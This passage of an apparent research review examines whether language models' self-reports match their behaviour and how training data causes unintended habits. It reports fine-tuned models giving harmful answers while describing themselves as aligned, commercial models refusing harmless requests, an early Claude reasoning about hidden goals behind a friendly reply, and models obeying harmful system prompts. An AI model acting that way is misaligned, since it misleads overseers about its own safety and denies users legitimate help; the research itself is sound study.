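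Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though with only 25 models even that could be due to chance. Contreras also found that, on a trait combining helpfulness with adapting to the user, self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with judging models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who checked self-reports only against a judging model might wrongly conclude that they were accurate.

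Questions about a specific task can predict a model's behaviour better than broad personality questionnaires. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models what they intended to do in a task, such as whether they would turn over cards carefully in a gambling game, and then had them do it. They varied settings such as the temperature and system prompt, and checked whether a model's behaviour changed along with its stated intentions. Within one conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 across tasks involving risk, honesty and giving in to others' opinions, which is about as high as in people, while broad personality scores did not predict behaviour.

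When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, 9 of the 11 models no longer showed a positive link between self-reports and behaviour. For giving in to others' opinions, the correlation fell from 0.47 to about zero. The models had mostly been acting in line with what they had just written. For honesty, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, so some self-reports do reflect a lasting tendency. Assigning personas made self-reports steadier from one conversation to the next, but it didn't restore the link with behaviour in any of the nine models.

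Questionnaires therefore measure a stable pattern in how a model answers questionnaires. This criticism weakens Costa and Vicente's comparison less than most, because they use the moral questions to detect changes between versions and make no claim about how moral each version is. It is a bigger problem when researchers treat a score as a character trait, as with the psychopathy scores in the brain-rot study.

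### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

Asking a model directly whether it is harmful has produced more hopeful results. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to repair them with correct answers or secure code. They scored the worst of ten answers to each of 320 provocative questions. They also asked the models to assess themselves in four formats, including a choice between two labels and a numerical rating. The table shows scores averaged over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

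| Training | Measured harm | Self-assessed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, including the originals, the rank correlation between measured and self-assessed harm was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can get useful information about a model's safety by asking the model.

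The table also shows that, after repair, the trivia models were about as harmful as the models trained on insecure code but rated themselves as much safer. The discrepancy came from the two smaller models, since the repair lowered the full-size model's measured harm to 0.18. A developer who relied on self-reports would have thought that all three repairs had worked.

Weckauff and colleagues then found models whose self-reports were wrong immediately after the bad training. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of bad data, showed each resulting model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled more.

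Models trained on bad financial, sports or medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of 150 trials. When asked each of 350 test questions ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 87% to 93% of the questions. Weckauff and colleagues call these coherent personas.

Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, yet on the same test they gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. Weckauff and colleagues call these inverted personas. The inversion was partial, because in the four formats from the earlier study these models rated themselves 0.28 to 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

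Each Qwen model came from a single training run, but the same division appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama models trained on bad financial, sports or medical data chose the misaligned description in 76% to 95% of trials, while the others chose it in 1% to 14%. The researchers don't know what distinguishes the two groups of data. The type of data can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 did describe itself as fairly misaligned after training on insecure code.

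In another test, Weckauff and colleagues showed each model its own earlier answer beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The insecure-code model chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The model trained on bad financial data chose its own harmful answers 99% of the time.

The researchers treat this as further evidence for the two kinds of persona. It adds less than it appears to, because the model's harmful replies were always paired with harmless invented ones, and vice versa. A model that always picked the harmless answer would claim all its harmless replies and none of its harmful ones, whether or not it could recognise its own writing. The test therefore measures much the same thing as the choice between two descriptions. Pairing two harmful answers, or two harmless ones,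 would test recognition better.

### Is a self-report more than role-play?

A model can call itself misaligned without knowing anything about its own workings. As Weckauff and colleagues point out, the persona selection model predicts that a model playing a malicious assistant will answer questions about itself as that character would. Vaugrante and colleagues also acknowledge that their models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspection.

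A self-report that is only role-play can still be useful evidence. If the same character answers users' questions and describes itself truthfully, a tester can learn from its self-description which character the model is playing. The coherent personas seem to work this way. The inverted personas do harm while claiming to be good, so a tester can't assume that a character's self-description is truthful.

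Training can also change what a model writes about itself without much change in how it behaves. Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen on 600 examples in which the assistant claimed to be conscious, and then on bad advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but they were hardly any more harmful.

Weckauff and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the models' internal activity. They found one direction that separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and another that separated answers in which a model described itself as misaligned from those in which it described itself as aligned. The two directions were nearly at right angles (cosine similarity close to zero), which suggests that a model can change in one respect without changing in the other. The researchers call this analysis preliminary.

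The near-right angle between the two directions doesn't explain the inverted personas, because it also appeared in the models that described themselves accurately. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular. These two also came from very different tasks, one involving answers to provocative questions and the other a choice of labels or numbers. A more informative experiment would strengthen the harmful direction and test whether the model's description of itself changed.

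Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, ran a similar experiment on moods in eight ordinary models with up to 27 billion parameters. They first trained probes, simple detectors that read a state such as happiness or boredom from a model's internal activity. After each turn of a conversation, they asked the model to rate that state from 0 to 9.

Artificially changing the model's internal state usually changed the rating in the expected direction, which suggests the ratings aren't entirely made up. But asking the question altered the state considerably, and the rating matched the state after the question much better than the state before it. In the cases with a clear link, the earlier state explained 2% of the variation in ratings and the later state explained 13.6%. In only 9 of 32 cases, a rating was more closely related to the probe for the state it was meant to measure than to the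 other three probes, so a rating of happiness might reflect interest instead.

Larger models did no better within the range tested, though the newest commercial models are far larger. If a dangerous tendency behaved like these moods, a model's answers about it could reflect how the model responds to being asked more than how it behaves with other users.

### One answer or ten

Weckauff and colleagues found that every model looked more harmful when they counted the worst of ten answers than when they took only one. If each answer to a question has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is

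1 − (1 − p)^10

When asked each question ten times, the insecure-code model gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions. If all the questions were equally risky, about 10% of individual answers would be harmful. If some questions always produced harmful answers and the rest never did, 65% would be. The result is compatible with any rate in between, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often users will see harm. Sampling one answer per question gives a fair estimate of that, but it misses many questions to which the model sometimes gives a harmful answer.

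Taking the worst of ten also magnifies the judging model's mistakes. If it wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful, a harmless model will appear to fail on 18% of the questions. Testers should test the original model the same way and report both figures for each version.

Scoring ten answers instead of one also affects how contradictory the inverted personas look. Weckauff and colleagues scored harm by the worst of ten answers, but they scored the model's choice between two descriptions of itself by the majority of ten. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time and also calls itself misaligned 10% of the time. Its self-description matches its behavior, but it would score 65% for harm and almost zero for describing itself as misaligned, as the insecure-code model did.

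The scoring can't explain all the findings. The model with bad security training must give harmful answers at least 30% of the time to reach its 97%. If it called itself misaligned equally often, the misaligned description would win a majority in about 5% of trials, or seven or eight out of 150, but it won none. The scoring also can't explain why models with similar rates of harm described themselves so differently. But comparing single answers on both tests would show how large the contradiction is.

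Repeating a question won't reveal behaviour that depends on a cue the question lacks, such as the coding format in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. Weckauff and colleagues asked their models to choose between the two descriptions in plain English, so an easy next test would be to put that choice inside a coding template. If the insecure-code model chose the misaligned description there, its self-description would depend on the same cue as its behaviour.

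## Audits of released models

In the experiments with cues, the researchers knew what was wrong with the training data. With a commercial model, outsiders usually see only the answers, and even the developer may not know which of its many data sets caused an odd answer. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI for behaviour that is normal in one setting but out of place in the one where it appeared. They then looked for the causes of such behaviour in Tülu 3, an assistant whose developer, Ai2, has published all its training data.

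### Lessons that nobody meant to teach

Developers assemble post-training data from many collections, or chunks. One might teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and another to write code. Each collection contains examples of a behaviour but rarely examples of where that behaviour should stop. It also has accidental features, such as a recurring phrase or layout. If most formally worded prompts come from a coding collection, formal wording becomes evidence that the user wants code. We should expect a model to learn this link, by the same reasoning as in the Bayes calculation for cues, although nobody planned it and every example may be correct.

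One of Tülu 3's training collections has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them are questions about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the example answers correctly say that he didn't. After training on these answers, Tülu 3 also answered that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. It had learned to reject questions of this form, whether or not the fact in them was true.

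### How SURF searches a model

Murray and colleagues found such faults with a program called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). A researcher first describes the fault in words, for example contradicting a user who is right. SURF draws up to five features at random from a long list, such as "asks for a yes or no answer" or "is about physics", and has a language model write a prompt that combines them. The tested model answers, and a judging model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault. Scores above 70 indicate a clear failure. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and makes their features more likely in the next round. The weight of feature a is

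w(a) = Σ_j s_j · [a ∈ A_j]

where s_j is the score of retained prompt j, A_j is its set of features, and the bracket equals 1 if the prompt has feature a and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose SURF has kept three prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 60. If the first two ask about a sum and only the last is in Russian, the weights are 170 and 60, so SURF is almost three times as likely to draw the sum as the Russian. A search typically tries 360 prompts per round for up to 20 rounds. The researchers usually ran 15 searches side by side, because each one tends to settle on different kinds of prompt.

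The table shows what percentage of the 75 prompts from each completed search produced the fault.

| Model | Needless code | Ignoring distress or other needs | Contradicting a user who is right | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 12 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 91 | 39 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 63 | 23 | 100 |
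| Gemini 3 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4 | 60 | 13 | 100 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 100 | 85 | 97 |

SURF looks for the worst prompts it can find, so these rates don't show how often users would see the failures. A rate of 100% means that SURF filled its list with harmless requests that the model refused, however rare such requests are in normal use. Comparisons between models are also rough. The list of features came from Tülu 3's own training prompts, which may make faults easier to find in that model. Claude Opus 4.5 judged answers for at least one of the faults and may have overlooked mistakes that it makes itself. But it had the highest rate of needless code among the commercial models, so the scoring can't have favoured it on every fault.

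Some of the failures are bizarre. A user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room and that his friend was crying. The model treated the message as an amusing riddle and gave "a donkey" as the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher", calling it dangerous and likely illegal. GPT-5.1 turned a few sentences about what to do in different kinds of weather into a computer program, apparently because the word "if" appeared repeatedly.

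To check that these failures weren't one-offs, the researchers took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to every version. The models generally still failed on tens of percent of the answers, and rewording lowered the failure rate only slightly. So a tester who repeated one of these prompts a few times would probably see the fault, but finding such a prompt is difficult.

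### A model that rejects correct sums

Marks and colleagues noticed that Claude Haiku 4.5 rejects some correct sums, and Murray and colleagues found that this depends systematically on the wording. The model answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts. It never answered "no" to "Is it true that 2+5=7?", but it always did when "correct" replaced "true". Putting brackets around 2+5 also removed the error.

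The researchers list 60 wordings, with a few duplicates. For 49 of them, either all or none of the 20 answers were "no". (In a few cases, such as whether 2+5≠7, "no" is the right answer.) A model that made this mistake at random at a fixed rate would have given mixed answers to nearly every wording. The behaviour can therefore look like noise to someone who doesn't keep track of the exact prompt.

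A learned link between certain phrasings and disagreement seems the more likely cause, as with the inventions in Tülu 3. Marks and colleagues blamed two incompatible pictures of the Assistant, but it is hard to see why the word "true" would bring out one picture and "correct" the other. Neither explanation is certain, because Murray and colleagues did not trace the fault to Claude's training data and found no rule that predicts which wordings cause it.

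Text before the question also makes faults of this kind less frequent. Tülu 3 rejected fewer true inventions when the prompt began with some earlier exchanges, even if those exchanges showed the model rejecting inventions. Claude models failed much less often with the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them, but still failed sometimes. The faults remain in the model, so a programmer who uses Claude without such a prompt may see faults that users of the chat app seldom see.

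### Tracing a fault to its data

For Tülu 3, the researchers could look for causes with a second program, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features). A language model first writes ten short descriptions of the prompt and ten of the answer for each of about 940,000 training examples. TURF then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups by meaning.

TURF has one model describe a faulty answer without being told what is wrong with it, and another pick out the descriptions most responsible for the fault. For each description picked, TURF finds the 1,000 closest descriptions of training answers and counts which features their prompts share. The main suspected cause is the feature of the user's prompt with the highest count. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes answered ordinary questions with code if they used elaborate language. TURF linked this to formal and elaborate vocabulary, which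 had a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding collection.

A high TURF count suggests a possible cause but doesn't prove it. TURF counts how often a feature accompanies the behaviour but doesn't compare this with how common the feature is overall. If 80% of all training prompts were polite, for example, politeness would score about 800 for almost any fault. To confirm the cause, a researcher still has to change the data, retrain the model and check whether the fault goes away.

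Murray and colleagues did this for the inventions. A model became less likely to reject real inventions when they removed the examples of false ones, and also when they added questions of the same form about real inventions, with correct answers. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions, so the changes did little harm to the behaviour that the developers wanted. Removing the whole collection on pushing back also made the model less likely to reject real inventions, which means that other examples of disagreement had contributed to the problem.

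Tülu 3 has a harmless habit of ending its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". It often does this because more than 100,000 training examples link the phrase to such problems, and 93% of the answers to these problems in the data contain it. Models trained without the phrase never used it. When the training data mixed examples with and without the phrase, how often models used it depended on the number of each. Frequency matching predicts this behaviour, which occurred here with the kind of data that developers actually use.

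A small part of the training data can be enough to cause errors. Only 220 prompts in Tülu 3's training collection, or about 0.02%, teach the model that Ai2 made it. As a result, its answers sometimes credit Ai2 with making other companies' models too.

Layout can also change how well a model appears to perform. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics training sets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. In the same set, 65% of the answers use sympy, a software tool for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run sympy, so it makes up the results. Adding LaTeX to problems without changing their meaning made the model use sympy 50% more often and get more answers wrong. Laying out 1,500 logic questions like Tülu 3's training data for extracting information from text made its answers 70% shorter and lowered its accuracy by 14%, while Qwen2,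 a model without that training, hardly changed. Two testers could therefore reach different conclusions about Tülu 3's reasoning because they formatted their questions differently.

Neither greater model size nor further training reliably removed these habits. The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters share fine-tuning data, and all three learned the accidental links, though the smallest did so most consistently. Later training, including reinforcement learning, strengthened some habits and weakened others, and the researchers couldn't predict which.

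Some of the training data was bad. One example answers a question about how to give a child a passion for reading with a story called "Alex's Literary Adventure". Tülu 3 learned to answer some simple questions with fiction in about 8% of cases. A developer could spot this problem by reading the examples, unlike the problem with the false inventions.

### Rules that contradict each other

Training data can also conflict because the developer's own rules contradict each other. A model spec sets out how a developer's models should behave, and developers use specs during training, for example by having a model grade answers against the rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in OpenAI's April 2025 spec, the only detailed one public at the time.

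They started with 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one, a user wants a punchy paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. After removing close duplicates, the researchers had over 300,000 scenarios. Twelve models answered them, and Claude 4 Opus scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 (extremely opposed) to 6 (extremely in favour). The disagreement on scenario x is

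D(x) = max_v SD(r_1^v, …, r_12^v)

where r_i^v is the score of model i on value v, and the formula takes whichever of the two values has the larger standard deviation. If six models score 1 and six score 4, the disagreement is 1.5, which is the threshold for a high score. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the spec. Three judging models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole spec and voted on each answer, which failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. In the scenarios with the highest disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% in those with the lowest. If five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could follow them all. For example, some requests are for information that has a legitimate research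 use but could also be used for harm. Answering may violate the safety rules, but refusing violates the rule to assume the user's best intentions.

That conclusion is plausible for the cases the researchers read, but the percentages are weaker evidence for it than they seem. In random scenarios, at least one of the five models failed 23.9% of the time and all five failed 1.1% of the time. Where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, the figures were 82.1% and 5.1%. Among scenarios where at least one model failed, all five failed in about 5% of the random ones and 6% of the high-disagreement ones. Most of the increase in cases where all five failed therefore comes from failures becoming more common overall, which would also happen if these requests were just harder to handle well.

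All five models can also fail because they share a habit. Every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Yet under the spec, models should present views from across the spectrum, and one of its examples is helping a tobacco company. Zhang and colleagues see this as a tension between the spec's rules on accuracy and its rules on open discussion. Another possible explanation is that the rules are clear and the models all learned to be too cautious.

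The judges themselves often disagreed about what the spec requires. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

On average, two judges agreed on 72% of the answers (P_o). The judges flagged 48.1%, 35.5% and 36.5% of the answers as faulty, an average of 40%. Judges who flagged 40% at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time (P_e). Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

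If one judge's objection were enough to fail an answer, all five models would have failed in 49.4% of the high-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7%. In one case where the judges disagreed, a user wanted their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the refusal as compliant, citing a rule that allows polite objections. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it as a violation because the spec allows users to have their own material transformed.

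### From conflicting rules to conflicting training signals

When graders like these help to train a model, their disagreements enter the training data. Mahajan and colleagues point out that annotators and training algorithms have to resolve conflicts between principles largely at their own discretion. Suppose 1,000 training requests fall under both a rule to be helpful and a rule to be careful. The graders prefer a helpful answer in 600 cases and a refusal in 400, and nothing in the requests explains the difference. A model that learns to imitate the preferred answers will match these frequencies, helping 60% of the time and refusing the rest.

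The graders' choices may also follow an accidental pattern. If one team graded all the requests that mention school and was stricter than the others, the word "school" could become a cue for refusal. Reinforcement learning might have a different effect. It reinforces whichever answer gets more reward on average, so if graders split 60/40 in favour of helping, the model could learn to always help, with no visible inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues trained no models, so nobody has shown how much of this happens with a real spec.

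The study also measures disagreement between models, not a model's disagreement with itself, because it uses only one answer from each model. If six models always scored 1 and six always scored 4, every model would be perfectly self-consistent, yet the disagreement would be high, about the same as it would be on average if all twelve chose between 1 and 4 at random.

The model families tended to express different values, which is some evidence that their responses aren't purely due to chance. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. But these averages don't show how consistent any one model is. A simple test would be to ask each OpenAI model the same questions 20 times and compare scenarios where the rules conflict with scenarios where they don't.

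### What developers have found in their own data

Developers can inspect training data that outsiders can't, but they also choose which faults to publish. Only faults that come from training are relevant here. For example, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on instructions added to the prompt, which would not be a training fault.

The clearest case of training data bringing out a strange character is in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. Anthropic reports that an early version sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a chicken company from fictional scenarios in an Anthropic paper. In one test, a user asked the model how it was. Its written reasoning listed goals such as dismissing concerns about animal welfare and putting the interests of Jones Foods first, but it then gave an ordinary, friendly reply.

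Anthropic believes the cause was about 150,000 public transcripts from the paper that had ended up in the pretraining data. They lacked the system prompts that explained the fictional setting, so the model learned to fill in the missing instructions itself. It did this mostly when a prompt used the paper's special tag for private reasoning or asked about animal welfare. These accidental cues worked much like the ones researchers build on purpose.

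Anthropic then trained the model on prompts from the paper, with answers based on the behaviour of an earlier model that the transcripts had not influenced. This removed most of the behaviour. Later versions were no less aligned when a prompt used the special tag, and Anthropic considers a broader effect on the model very unlikely. However, Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to the paper.

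Missing data contributed to a different problem in early versions of Opus 4, which obeyed harmful system prompts that the finished model almost always resists. When a system prompt told them to help sell sham medical products through an advice app, they complied in almost every case. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning data set with harmful system prompts, though it doesn't think this was the sole cause.

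The same card also contains a direct test of self-consistency. An auditing model presented a controversial view and asked for Claude's opinion, then went back and presented the opposite view. Anthropic found "remarkable consistency" in the answers.

A wrong training signal can also conflict with what a model works out for itself. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic describes "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning during training switched back and forth between two answers. In one geometry problem, the correct area was 24, but training had mistakenly rewarded 48. The model repeatedly calculated 24 but kept writing 48, and finally gave 48 as its answer. Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with a wrong reward label. It also found internal activity promoting "48" while the model was still reading the problem, which suggests that the model had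 memorised the answer.

Anthropic did not see such distressed reasoning in ordinary trial use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training. It discusses answer thrashing again in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). According to *Answer Thrashing*, an outside summary, the behavior appeared in about 0.01% of transcripts, roughly 70% less often than with Opus 4.6.

An early version of Opus 4.6 also sometimes answered English questions in other languages. A reply in Russian would have looked random to a user, but Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that researchers found the training data responsible with the help of a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. In the faulty examples, the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

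Training rewards can also cause such oddities. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins, starting with GPT-5.1. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward used to train it turned out to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy answers as in others.

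The reward applied only when the prompt included the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of the creatures became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and suggests that reusing a model's answers as training data can spread such a habit. The trait developers had encouraged in the Nerdy persona had spread to the default Assistant, though it remained much stronger in the Nerdy persona.

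OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and staff soon noticed that it mentioned goblins when they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI then added an instruction to the Codex prompt telling the model not to mention them. The model still has the habit, and OpenAI has published a command that lets users remove the instruction.
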